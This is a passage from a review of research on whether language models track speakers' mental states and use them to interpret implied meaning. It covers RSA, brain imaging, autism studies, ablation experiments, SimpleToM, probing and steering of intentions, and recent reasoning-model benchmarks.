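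Reading experiments suggest the same thing. According to *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (2012), "Some squirrels hibernate" can convey that not all squirrels do if the speaker is an expert. If the speaker isn't, it can convey only that they don't know whether all squirrels do.

Degen describes RSA as an account of the best answer a listener could reach, which leaves open the mental steps people take to reach it. Calculating the probabilities exactly would take far too long in most real conversations, so people must approximate them. As Fried and colleagues point out, researchers also have to supply a short list of things the speaker might have said, and real user messages don't come with one.

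Researchers have not settled how best to model speakers with partial knowledge either. In *RSA models with partially informed speakers*, Schwarz criticises two models in the online textbook that accompanies the article by Scontras and colleagues. He finds one model's predictions very implausible and the other model very complicated, and proposes a simpler version.

### The causal claim, step by step

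With this in place, the suspicion about language models becomes an argument:

1. What a user means depends on what the user believes, knows or wants.
2. Models track these things badly.
3. Models rely on this tracking when they interpret what a user says.
4. Therefore models miss the meaning because they track these things badly.

If a model interprets hints only by matching them to familiar patterns, poor tracking of beliefs does not directly cause its mistakes. Better tracking would not help unless the model also started using it to interpret hints.

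The first step holds for only some remarks. "It's cold in here" can be a request or a complaint, depending on whether the speaker knows the heater is broken. "Could you close the door?" is a request almost regardless of what the speaker knows. The second step is truer of small open models than of GPT-5.

In RSA, a listener can misread a speaker for several other reasons. The listener might not consider that the speaker could have said "all", might have mistaken expectations about the world, or might not notice what question the speaker is answering. A wrong reading alone does not show which of these happened.

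On the EPITOME tests, text-davinci-002 ignored what the speaker knew about the heater, as the argument predicts, but it also failed to infer that "some" meant "not all" when David had seen every pizza. David's knowledge had no gaps to allow for in that case, so weak tracking of what he knew can't easily explain the mistake. More likely, the model did not compare "some" with the "all" David could have said, or did not apply that comparison to the number of pizzas.

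### Evidence from brain imaging

Processing language and reasoning about minds largely depend on different parts of the human brain. Mahowald and colleagues review evidence that the language areas respond when people hear or read sentences but not when they reason about other people's mental states. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still handle complicated social situations.

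*Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports brain scans of 43 people as they listened to stories and dialogues, watched silent animations and films, or heard an explanatory text that didn't refer to anyone's thoughts. The brain's theory-of-mind areas closely tracked material rich in mental states, with or without language, but tracked the explanatory text only weakly.

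These findings show that theory of mind is not just part of knowing a language. They don't show which of these abilities people need to understand implied meanings, but imaging evidence suggests that people use both. *Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues* compared the brain's response to non-literal and literal speech. Non-literal speech produced the most significant extra activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is usually considered part of the language system. It also produced more activity in the temporo-parietal junctions and the medial prefrontal cortex, which researchers usually connect with theory of mind. A 2023 meta-analysis by Hauptman, Blank and Fedorenko, cited in *On Emergent Social World Models*, also attributes non-literal language to both systems.

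The brain areas that process meaning and those that track other minds overlap only partly. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, found that several areas respond to the meaning of sentences and stories and also to nonverbal tasks about other minds. Two areas in the right hemisphere responded more strongly to the nonverbal tasks.

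*Individual Differences in Indirect Speech Act Processing Found Outside the Language Network* argues that pragmatics draws on communicative skills partly separate from both ordinary language processing and general theory of mind, and is not simply a combination of the two, though the researchers can't rule out some shared processing. None of these studies establishes cause, because a brain area may be active during a task without being necessary for it.

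### Evidence from autism and individual differences

The usual argument that weak tracking of minds causes missed meaning is based on autism. *Intracranial recordings reveal high-frequency activity in the human temporal-parietal cortex* makes a typical version of it, arguing that because autistic children with impaired theory of mind fail to understand complex non-literal statements, understanding such statements must involve theory of mind.

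The link is weaker when researchers also consider grammar and vocabulary. *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind* reports that autistic children's performance on stories involving irony is associated with their theory of mind, while their ability to notice that a statement gives too little information is associated with their grammar and vocabulary.

This matters for the example of the tests, because using "some" when "all" is true is a standard case of giving too little information. RSA describes the step from "some" to "not all" as reasoning about a speaker. But if the speaker is well informed, a child may be able to take that step just by knowing the words well and how they differ. The child is more likely to need theory of mind when the speaker may not know the full answer.

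*Opening New Worlds of Meaning*, a review of research on figurative language in autism, makes a similar point about individual children. One child may struggle because of limited vocabulary and grammar, while another with strong language skills may read everything literally because of weak theory of mind. The review cites a large clinical sample in which about 84% had a language impairment, so comparing autistic and non-autistic children without measuring language could make theory of mind look more important than it is.

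Language skills don't fully explain missed meaning either. *Judging meaning* notes that many autistic people have no difficulty with grammar or vocabulary but still find conversation hard. The same researchers designed a test of implied meanings that kept other language demands low, and found in a non-autistic group that it measured something separate from core language skills.

Differences within the general population offer another test of the link. If all pragmatic skills depended on a single ability to read minds, people good at one pragmatic task should tend to be good at the others. *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* tested 776 people for eight hours each and found three clusters of skills. One depends on knowing social conventions, another on interpreting tone of voice, and the third on reasoning about causes using knowledge of the world. Sammy Floyd and Olessia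 Jouravlev were the lead authors, and the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025, as MIT News reported.

An earlier version of the paper, *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, reports that 376 people completed 18 tasks in the first experiment. The clusters appeared even after the researchers controlled for IQ, so they don't just reflect differences in general intelligence. However, the researchers named the clusters only after seeing which tasks went together, and recognising a sarcastic tone or a breach of convention may also involve some thought about the speaker's mind. The results are evidence against a single skill underlying all the tasks, but theory of mind could still play a part within the clusters.

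Some pragmatic inferences seem to depend more on reasoning ability. In one game, a speaker can use only one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so the blue square is more likely. RSA gives it a probability of 0.6, with the same settings as in the example of the tests. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports that both logical reasoning and theory of mind affect how people play a similar game that uses symbols instead of words.

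Ryzhova, in a doctoral dissertation, studied atypicality inferences. For example, if someone bothers to mention that Mary paid at the shop, a listener may conclude that she often doesn't. Giving people a second task at the same time had no reliable effect on how often they drew such inferences, and neither did their social traits or their experience with language. There was some evidence that reasoning ability mattered.

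The human evidence therefore supports the causal claim for irony and for remarks that depend on what the speaker knows. It supports the claim much less for other implied meanings, which people can often understand through knowledge of the language, familiarity with conventions or general reasoning. Language models may also divide these tasks among their parts differently from human brains, so this evidence can suggest where to look in a model but can't replace tests on models.

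### Do models use the same machinery for both?

*On Emergent Social World Models*, by Polina Tsvilodub and her colleagues at Tübingen and Johns Hopkins, reports the most direct test on language models. It compares two hypotheses: functional integration, in which a model uses much of the same internal machinery for theory of mind and pragmatics, and functional specialisation, in which it uses different machinery for each. Only integration would support the causal claim, because a weakness in tracking minds would then directly affect interpretation.

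The researchers first tested 48 open models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 16 datasets on pragmatics and 22 on theory of mind. All were multiple-choice, and the researchers counted the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer.

Models that scored higher on theory of mind also tended to score higher on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone proves little, because larger models did better on both. The 48 models are also not fully independent, since many are different sizes or versions of the same model.

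The researchers therefore compared two ways of predicting a model's pragmatics score. Both accounted for its size and whether it was a base model or had further training. One added the model's theory-of-mind score, and the other added its scores on two tests of general language ability. These were BLiMP, in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and SNLI, in which it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the theory-of-mind score gave clearly better predictions.

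This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but general ability could still explain the result. Choosing between two sentences is much simpler than following a story. Tests of theory of mind and tests of pragmatics often both use a short story, a question and a few possible answers, so a model that is good at reading stories would tend to do well on both.

A further prediction was that, given enough information about a model, its expected accuracy should be the same on theory of mind tests as on pragmatics tests. The researchers found no difference, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large one. Even equal scores wouldn't show that models solve both kinds of test in the same way.

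### Switching off part of a model

Correlations can't show what happens inside a model, so Tsvilodub and her colleagues also intervened in 20 of the models. They adapted a technique neuroscientists use to find the brain's theory-of-mind areas, which compares activity during a task that requires reasoning about minds with activity during a similar task that doesn't.

One story is a false-belief test like Sally-Anne, in which someone moves Tom's keys while he is out. The matching control story uses an outdated printed bus schedule, and the model must say when the bus leaves according to the schedule. Both stories involve information that is no longer true, but only Tom's involves a belief. The researchers used GPT-5, which was not among the models they studied, to write 100 new items for each kind of story.

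The experiment then had three steps:

- Find the units. For each unit (a single number in the output of one of the model's layers), the researchers compared its activity just before the answer in the two kinds of story. They selected the units with the largest reliable differences, up to 1% of the total.
- Switch them off. They set the selected units to zero, which researchers call ablation. As a control, they separately zeroed an equal number of units whose activity differed least between the stories.
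- Test the model again. They measured its accuracy on theory of mind, pragmatics and general language, using only the theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets on which the intact model had beaten chance.

The researchers repeated this with several localizers, which are sets of stories for finding the relevant units. Besides false beliefs and desires, the stories covered harmful intentions, players' beliefs in games about money, and communicative intent (irony and deceit).

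Averaged over all models and localizers, zeroing the selected units reduced performance in both theory of mind and pragmatics more than zeroing the control units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for functional integration.

However, roughly three quarters of this damage also occurred in the control ablation, where the researchers zeroed units with no apparent connection to theory of mind. The estimated fall in pragmatics was 0.30 on the scale of the statistical analysis (not percentage points), only 0.07 more than in the control. The fall in theory of mind was 0.25, which was 0.06 more than in the control.

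The evidence that the ablation affected pragmatics more than general language ability is also weak. The estimated difference was 0.17, but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.07 to 0.41. Because that interval includes zero, the data don't clearly show a difference. The fall in general language ability was not clearly above zero either, but its interval reached 0.35, so the experiment doesn't rule out harm to general language ability.

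The localizers also differ greatly in their results, which the averages don't show. The table covers the simplest version of each, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. "Extra fall" is the fall beyond that caused by the control ablation, so a negative number means the control caused a larger fall.

| Stories used to find the units | Extra fall in theory of mind | Extra fall in pragmatics | Total fall in general language |
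|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs and desires | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| Beliefs in money games | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
| Harmful intentions | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
| Irony and deceit | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |

Only the localizers based on false beliefs and on money games had the predicted effect. Zeroing the units found with the money games had the largest effect, but it also clearly damaged general language ability, so those units may do something the model needs for many tasks.

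The result for irony and deceit is the most surprising, because these stories are the closest to pragmatics. If understanding what a speaker intends depends on a shared set of units, this localizer should have found them. Yet zeroing the units it identified did no more damage to pragmatics than zeroing the control units, and with a stricter version of the localizer it did slightly less.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling, and the format of the task may partly explain it. In the other stories, the model completed a statement about what had happened or what someone believed. Here it had to label a remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The selected units were also concentrated in the model's last layers, so they may have had more to do with choosing a label than with working out the speaker's intention. If so, the localizer did not find units that work out intention,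 and its result is weak evidence about whether such units exist.

The researchers also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects and their properties. In a typical item, the model reads what several boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. For most localizers, including false beliefs and money games, accuracy fell more on this test than on any other. The effect on tests of analogy was smaller or followed a different pattern. The box test doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, so at least some of the units that theory of mind and pragmatics share probably have a more general function.

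The experiment tested only open models, only in English, and those models are now well behind the best commercial systems. The researchers found no clear sign that the effects differed between the small and large models they tested.

### Conventions, general ability and state tracking

Learned conventions can explain how models get many implied meanings right. Conventions often begin as solutions to a practical problem. For example, Fried and colleagues describe a game in which players repeatedly discuss the same photographs and shorten "the strange bike with three wheels" to "strange bike". A newcomer or a language model can then learn the short form without the reasoning behind it.

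Some linguists go further and treat the step from "some" to "not all" as part of grammar, as if the sentence contained a silent "only". On this view, listeners can find the stronger meaning without reasoning about the speaker. But people interpret "some" differently depending on what the speaker has seen, and neither a convention nor a silent "only" predicts this without a further step. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, also argue that fixed conventions are not enough and that listeners use what they know about the speaker and the context.

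These explanations can be combined. Degen describes work by Franke and Bergen in which grammar supplies the possible readings of a sentence and RSA chooses between them. The combination explained people's judgements better than either account alone. A model might similarly have learned the possible readings of "some" from its training text but choose badly between them because it fails to account for what the speaker knows. Weak tracking of minds would then cause some mistakes even if the model had learned most implied meanings as conventions.

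General ability is harder to separate from theory of mind, because a model has to follow the instructions and understand the story to do well on either kind of test, and larger models do both better. The comparison with BLiMP and SNLI shows that basic language ability is not the whole explanation. Controlling for scores on tests that are as long and complicated as the theory-of-mind stories, but don't involve anyone's beliefs, would give stronger evidence.

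The most serious alternative explanation is weak state tracking, or trouble keeping an up-to-date record of where things are and what has changed. The entity-tracking results point to it, as do the gains Yi and colleagues achieved with an external record of events. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that whether a test involved what characters could perceive predicted models' scores better than any other aspect of theory of mind they distinguished.

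State tracking also overlaps with theory of mind. An assistant that forgets that the test run crashed will interpret "some of the tests pass" as if the user knew all the results, even if it can reason well about what people know once it has the facts right. In that case, a reliable record of events would help more than training on false-belief stories.

Weak tracking of minds is a plausible cause of some missed meanings, mainly when the right reading depends on what a particular speaker knows. It is a poor explanation for mistakes about conventional hints. Evidence from humans supports a link between tracking minds and understanding irony, but the ablations of units found with irony and deceit do not support one in models.

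A more decisive experiment would take messages that a model misreads and add the missing fact about the user, such as that they have seen only half of the test results. If the model then interpreted "some" correctly, its original mistake would have come from failing to track what the user knew. If it still assumed that some tests had failed, the problem would be how it used that information.

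## Recognising an intention without acting on it

Researchers have already run similar experiments on simpler stories. They ask a model what a character knows, then ask a second question that depends on the answer, and sometimes repeat the second question with the first answer added as a reminder. Many models answer the first question correctly but get the second one wrong.

### What a character knows and what they do next

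Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, each about someone who lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? She isn't.
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay.
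- Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? It was.

The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind, and the other two test applied theory of mind. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories about everyday situations, such as second-hand sales and locked phones, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers all accepted.

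The version of *SimpleToM* that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 covers 21 models, including these:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
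| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 10 or 15% is much worse than guessing. These models usually gave the answer that would have been right if Mary had known about the mould.

GPT-4o's written reasoning on another story shows how this can happen. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o noted that the snake was hidden, but reasoned about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that it was there. It predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although someone who saw only a heavy toolbox would be more likely to offer help.

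Gu and colleagues tried three ways of helping GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, but no model reached 40% accuracy on judgement. Showing the model the awareness question again, along with its earlier answer, helped most. Accuracy on behaviour rose to 83% for GPT-4o, 90% for Llama and 97% for Claude. On judgement, Claude reached 84%, but GPT-4o reached only 42% and Llama 26%.

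The reminder repeated a conclusion the model had already reached and showed that awareness was relevant, but it added no facts to the story. For Claude, at least, most of the original errors therefore came from not using that conclusion. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3 70B, which scored 97% on belief questions from the same benchmark but 76% on action questions. A method that first reduces the story to what the character knows raised the action score to 93%.

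The main character in the benchmark's stories is always unaware of the problem, so a model that answered "no" to every awareness question would score 100% without understanding any of the stories. This may explain why the very small Llama 3.2 1B scored 92% on awareness, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62%. Adding matching stories in which the character knows about the problem would show how much of each awareness score comes from a tendency to answer "no".

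The judgement question is also somewhat ambiguous. "Was that reasonable?" normally means "Did Mary act sensibly given what she knew?", but a model might read it as "Is buying mouldy chips a good idea?" The behaviour question lacks this ambiguity, so it gives better evidence of a gap. Even on the behaviour question, the gap depended on the topic. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they judged awareness, which Gu and colleagues suggest may be an effect of safety training.

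### Replying to remarks that aren't literal

SimpleToM tests models with questions about characters in a story. An assistant, however, has to reply to someone, usually without first being asked what that person meant. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) therefore scored free-form replies. They took stories with indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphors from the multiple-choice test by Hu, Floyd and colleagues and had a model write what the listener would say next.

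Scoring free replies is difficult, because there are many good ways to answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to write two reference replies for each remark. One answered a speaker who had stated the true meaning plainly, and the other answered a speaker who had meant the words literally. GPT-4 then judged which of the two the tested reply resembled more. A reply counted as correct if

sim(reply, reply to true meaning) > sim(reply, reply to literal meaning)

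where sim stands for GPT-4's judgement of similarity in the context of the story. Since there are only two options, chance is again 50%. Nine students judged a set of replies by whether they reflected the true meaning. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 77% of the time, almost as often as the students agreed with one another.

The five models were Llama 2 chat models in three sizes, Mistral 7B Instruct and Zephyr 7B, all open models now several generations old. They averaged only 50 to 55%, doing best on indirect requests and worse than chance on remarks that flouted conversational maxims. In one story, someone discussing a bad date with another person remarks on the pleasant weather, and models did not recognise this as an attempt to change the subject. The same models were better at identifying the meaning of maxim-flouting remarks in the multiple-choice version. For the other kinds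 of remark, the difference between the two formats varied from model to model.

Yerukola and colleagues then gave the models increasing amounts of help. When Mistral had to write down the speaker's intention before replying, it scored 60%. Telling the model what kind of language was used, for example that Kelly was being ironic, helped only slightly. Mistral reached 75%, the best result of any model, when the prompt gave both the speaker's true intention and the kind of language used.

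In that last condition, the model didn't have to infer the intention, yet a quarter of its replies were still more like the answer to a literal remark. Some of these may have been good replies. In one story, Kelly says she has a list of a million books to read over the summer. The literal reference reply calls this an ambitious reading list, which a friend who understood the exaggeration might well say. The 75% is therefore a rough measure of how well the model used the intention. The improvement is more informative than the score because it shows that many of the original errors came from failing to infer the intention or keep track of it.

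### Reading an intention from a model's internal activity

Asking a model what a speaker meant may prompt an inference it would not have made while writing an ordinary reply. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, avoids this problem by looking for a representation of the speaker's intention inside the model just before it replies.

The experiment uses messages from someone who has made something. In one version, the sender wants recognition and writes, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." In the other, the sender wants an evaluation and asks the model to be blunt about the flaws. Both messages end with the same words, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon made 120 messages about 60 objects, using eight wordings for each intention.

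The next step is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from a model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that make up this activity at one layer, the probe estimates

P(sender wants recognition | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising phrases. As a control, a second classifier received only the words of the message.

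At its best layer, the probe identified the intention every time in all six open models, while the word-based classifier did no better than chance. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 74% in an early layer to 100% two thirds of the way through the network. The probe also reached 99% on the base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, so these models had already gained the information from text prediction alone.

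Only the senders who wanted an evaluation gave an instruction, so the probe might have detected just the presence of an instruction. Kwon repeated the test on four models with messages in which the other senders also gave an instruction, such as asking the model just to celebrate with them. Accuracy at the best layer was still between 96 and 100%.

Kwon then checked whether the replies honoured the wish for recognition, which meant acknowledging the achievement without offering feedback. Kwon scored them using a list of typical feedback phrases. In a check on 60 replies, these scores matched the majority judgement of three human raters, including Kwon, 88% of the time.

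| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 96% |

Three of six models often offered feedback that the sender hadn't asked for, while the other three seldom did. The failure does not simply disappear as models grow, since a seventh model, Qwen2.5 32B, honoured the sender's wish about 78% of the time, and Mistral 7B did better than the larger Qwen2.5 14B.

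The last column shows the results of steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. Kwon trained a classifier of the same kind on a layer chosen by trial and error and added its weights to the activity in that layer:

h′ = h + α · m · w

Here w has length one, m is the average size of the activity in that layer, and α sets the strength of the change. In the three models that often failed, steering made the replies much more likely to honour the wish, with no change to the prompt.

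An explicit instruction worked about as well, raising Qwen2.5 3B from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model treated the vaguer instruction as permission to help.

Kwon concludes that models represent the intention more reliably than they act on it. The probe results support the first half of this claim, although the main task is easy because a sender who wants an evaluation asks for one outright. In a harder version, the sender only implies a wish, for example by saying that the object is a birthday present for their mother or is going into a portfolio. The probe still scored between 87 and 95%, compared with 65% for the word-based classifier, but the failure to act on the intention was weaker in this version and varied more between models.

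The steering results are harder to interpret. When Kwon applied the same steering to requests for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models almost stopped giving it, falling from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. Llama fell from 68% to 42%. Kwon argues that steering does more than switch feedback off, because the direction w is almost unrelated to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But a change in activity can suppress feedback without lying along that second direction. Users would want a model that gives feedback only to those who ask for it, and steering mostly didn't achieve this in the Qwen models.

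The comparison with random changes is also close. Kwon used 24 messages to count how much steering in each direction changed the number of replies with feedback. The learned direction had a larger effect than any of 48 random ones in the two smaller Qwen models, but by only one reply in each. In Llama, it tied with the strongest random direction on short replies but clearly beat the random ones on longer replies. In Qwen2.5 3B, the effect mostly wore off in longer replies. Feedback appeared in 17 of 24 longer steered replies, compared with 3 of 24 short ones.

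The default figures also show that the models made some use of the intention. The three models that often failed offered feedback in 35 to 43% of replies to people who wanted recognition and in 68 to 80% of replies to people who wanted criticism. The scoring may count some sensible replies as failures. One sender mentioned a short story but didn't include it, and Qwen offered to read it and give feedback. Qwen had no story to praise yet, so offering to read it was reasonable, even if the offer of feedback was unwelcome.

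One independent researcher ran the study, which tests one narrow contrast thoroughly. In a second contrast, between wanting to vent and wanting a solution, Qwen2.5 3B showed the same pattern, but Llama had little gap to close. In a third, between wanting support and wanting help, the probe scored 71 to 86%, but steering did no better than random changes. All the models are open and have at most 32 billion parameters. The study's best evidence is therefore for a gap between available information and behaviour in three small models.

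### When a model won't commit to an answer

A model can also seem to miss something it has worked out. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found this with faux pas, remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know an important fact. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

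GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other tests in the study, including irony and hints, but scored clearly below them on this one. It recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, it usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. Of 349 responses from GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, only two said that the speaker knew.

The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew. It might have identified both possibilities but failed to rank them. Or it might have ranked them correctly but not committed to the more likely one. The researchers then asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which rules out the first two explanations unless it had simply learned to say that people don't know things.

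A second experiment tested that possibility with three versions of each of six new stories. The speaker seemed not to know the important fact in one version and seemed to know it in another, and the third was neutral. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. Its responses expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 cases for the neutral version, compared with 6 of 90 when the speaker seemed not to know the fact.

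Llama 2 70B beat people on the original faux pas test but failed this control. It gave much the same answers whether the speaker seemed to know the fact or the story gave no hint either way. Its high score probably came from a tendency to assume that the speaker didn't know, which could also inflate awareness scores in SimpleToM. The model that understood the stories better had therefore received the lower score on the original test.

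Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from measures to make it more factual, including training against making things up. This is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that training for comparison. Whether GPT-4 was wrong is also debatable. Nothing in the story establishes what Lisa knew, so "it's unclear" is defensible as a strict answer. It is less useful in conversation, because a friend who wanted to comfort Jill would start from the more likely explanation, that Lisa meant no harm.

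### Missing inference, unused inference or learned caution

These experiments suggest that when a model's reply misses the point, the model may never have inferred the user's intention, may have inferred it without using it, or may have learned not to act on conclusions it can't be sure of. All three can produce the same reply, and different models may fail for different reasons.

A model has to use the story to infer what Mary knows, then use that to infer what she will do, and it may fail at either step. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that ordinary benchmarks don't test whether a model has a consistent understanding of how mental states cause behaviour. Without one, a model could correctly say that Mary is unaware of the mould but be unable to reliably predict what she will do. GPT-4o's judgement scores in SimpleToM fit this explanation,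 because they were low even after the reminder. Claude's scores after the reminder don't, because it could usually make the second inference once it was reminded of its answer to the first.

Claude's original errors could still have arisen in two ways. It may have inferred Mary's ignorance only when asked about it, or it may have inferred it every time but ignored it when predicting what she would do. We can't tell which from the effect of the reminder, since it would help in both cases. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, add that success with help doesn't prove that a model already had all the knowledge it needed, nor does continued failure prove that it lacks the ability.

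A better test would combine the methods of SimpleToM and Kwon. Researchers could train a probe on stories with aware and unaware characters, then apply it while the model answers the behaviour question. If the probe couldn't detect whether Mary knew about the mould, the model had probably not made the inference at that point. If it could, researchers could then change that part of the model's internal activity to represent Mary as aware. If the model's prediction stayed the same, that would suggest it wasn't using the information. If the model now predicted that Mary would report the mould, it was using the information, and the error must lie somewhere else.

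Learned caution leads to different predictions. A cautious model should give the right answer when asked which interpretation is more likely, and reply more appropriately when told that a reasonable guess is welcome. The caution should also be weaker in versions of the model from before the training that caused it. Strachan and colleagues tested only the first prediction.

Caution can't explain most of the errors in SimpleToM, where models chose a definite wrong answer. It doesn't fit Kwon's results well either, because offering unwanted feedback is closer to being too eager. Kwon suggests that the models may differ in how strongly they tend to offer feedback, whatever the sender wants. They could have learned that habit too when they were trained as assistants. Comparing the replies of the base and trained models would show whether they did, but Kwon used the base models only to look for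 the intention.

### Do current reasoning models still show the gap?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to consider what someone knows. Several recent ones are still better at recognising mental states than at using that information, but how much better depends heavily on the model and the test.

GPT-5, for example, predicted almost perfectly where Alice would look in Yongsatianchot's violin experiment, whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high. The behaviour questions in SimpleToM also require using a belief to predict behaviour, but GPT-5 got more than a third of them wrong. One difference is that the violin story closely follows a famous puzzle about beliefs, while nothing in the Pringles story indicates that Mary's beliefs matter. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Raising o1's reasoning effort increased its behaviour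 score in SimpleToM by only about one percentage point.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference between models, using real counselling and persuasion dialogues. In one task, the model reads part of a dialogue and identifies what a speaker believes, wants or feels. In the other, it receives only a description of the speaker's mental state and has to choose which of four continuations fits. GPT-5 scored 93 to 95% on the first task and 15 to 17% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were much closer together, at 98 to 99% and 80 to 87%.

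Guessing would score 25% on the second task, so GPT-5 chose wrong options more often than it would have by guessing. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the right one. When the researchers replaced them with continuations from unrelated dialogues, GPT-5 scored over 90% on counselling and emotional support and 62% on persuasion. The original options may be unusually hard, but a professional counsellor got all 20 items in a sample right. The task is also less natural than a conversation because it leaves out the earlier messages. GPT-5's low score therefore shows that it could not distinguish between similar options from a description of someone's mental state, which is a narrower failure than being unable to use mental states at all.

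*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could act on what their partners knew. Several copies of a model controlled characters in a simulated house, each with private information and a limited number of messages. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3% of attempts, although it correctly answered 44% of the questions about what its partners knew. A Gemini Pro model succeeded in 7% and answered 63% correctly.

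The gap on these hard tasks is partly a result of how the researchers generated them. They mostly used examples that leading models had failed to complete, which makes low success rates likely. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and Gemini Pro completed 39% of the tasks and answered 28% of the questions correctly. In the persuasion test by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 also did slightly better at acting than at answering questions.

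Results on whether reasoning helps are mixed. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models coped better with altered prompts and stories. They think this is because the models find the right solution more reliably, rather than because the models have a new kind of theory of mind. But in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, leading reasoning models did significantly worse than older models in experiments built into an interactive game.

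*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks. Reasoning models did better on one, worse on another and had mixed results on the third, which asks about beliefs nested up to four levels deep. On that third benchmark, o3's accuracy fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The study limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, which is roughly that length, so some of these responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

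The newest scores come from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which used 891 of the SimpleToM questions. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%. These figures combine all three kinds of question, so they don't show the size of the gap. They are also hard to compare with the original results, because a version of GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% in *Jev-ToM* but only 24.4% in the study by Gu and colleagues.

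None of these newer tests scores an ordinary reply to an indirect message. The tests that do, by Yerukola and colleagues and by Kwon, cover only open models released in 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how often today's leading assistants recognise what a user wants but ignore it in their reply.

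## What human feedback rewards, and which skills improve

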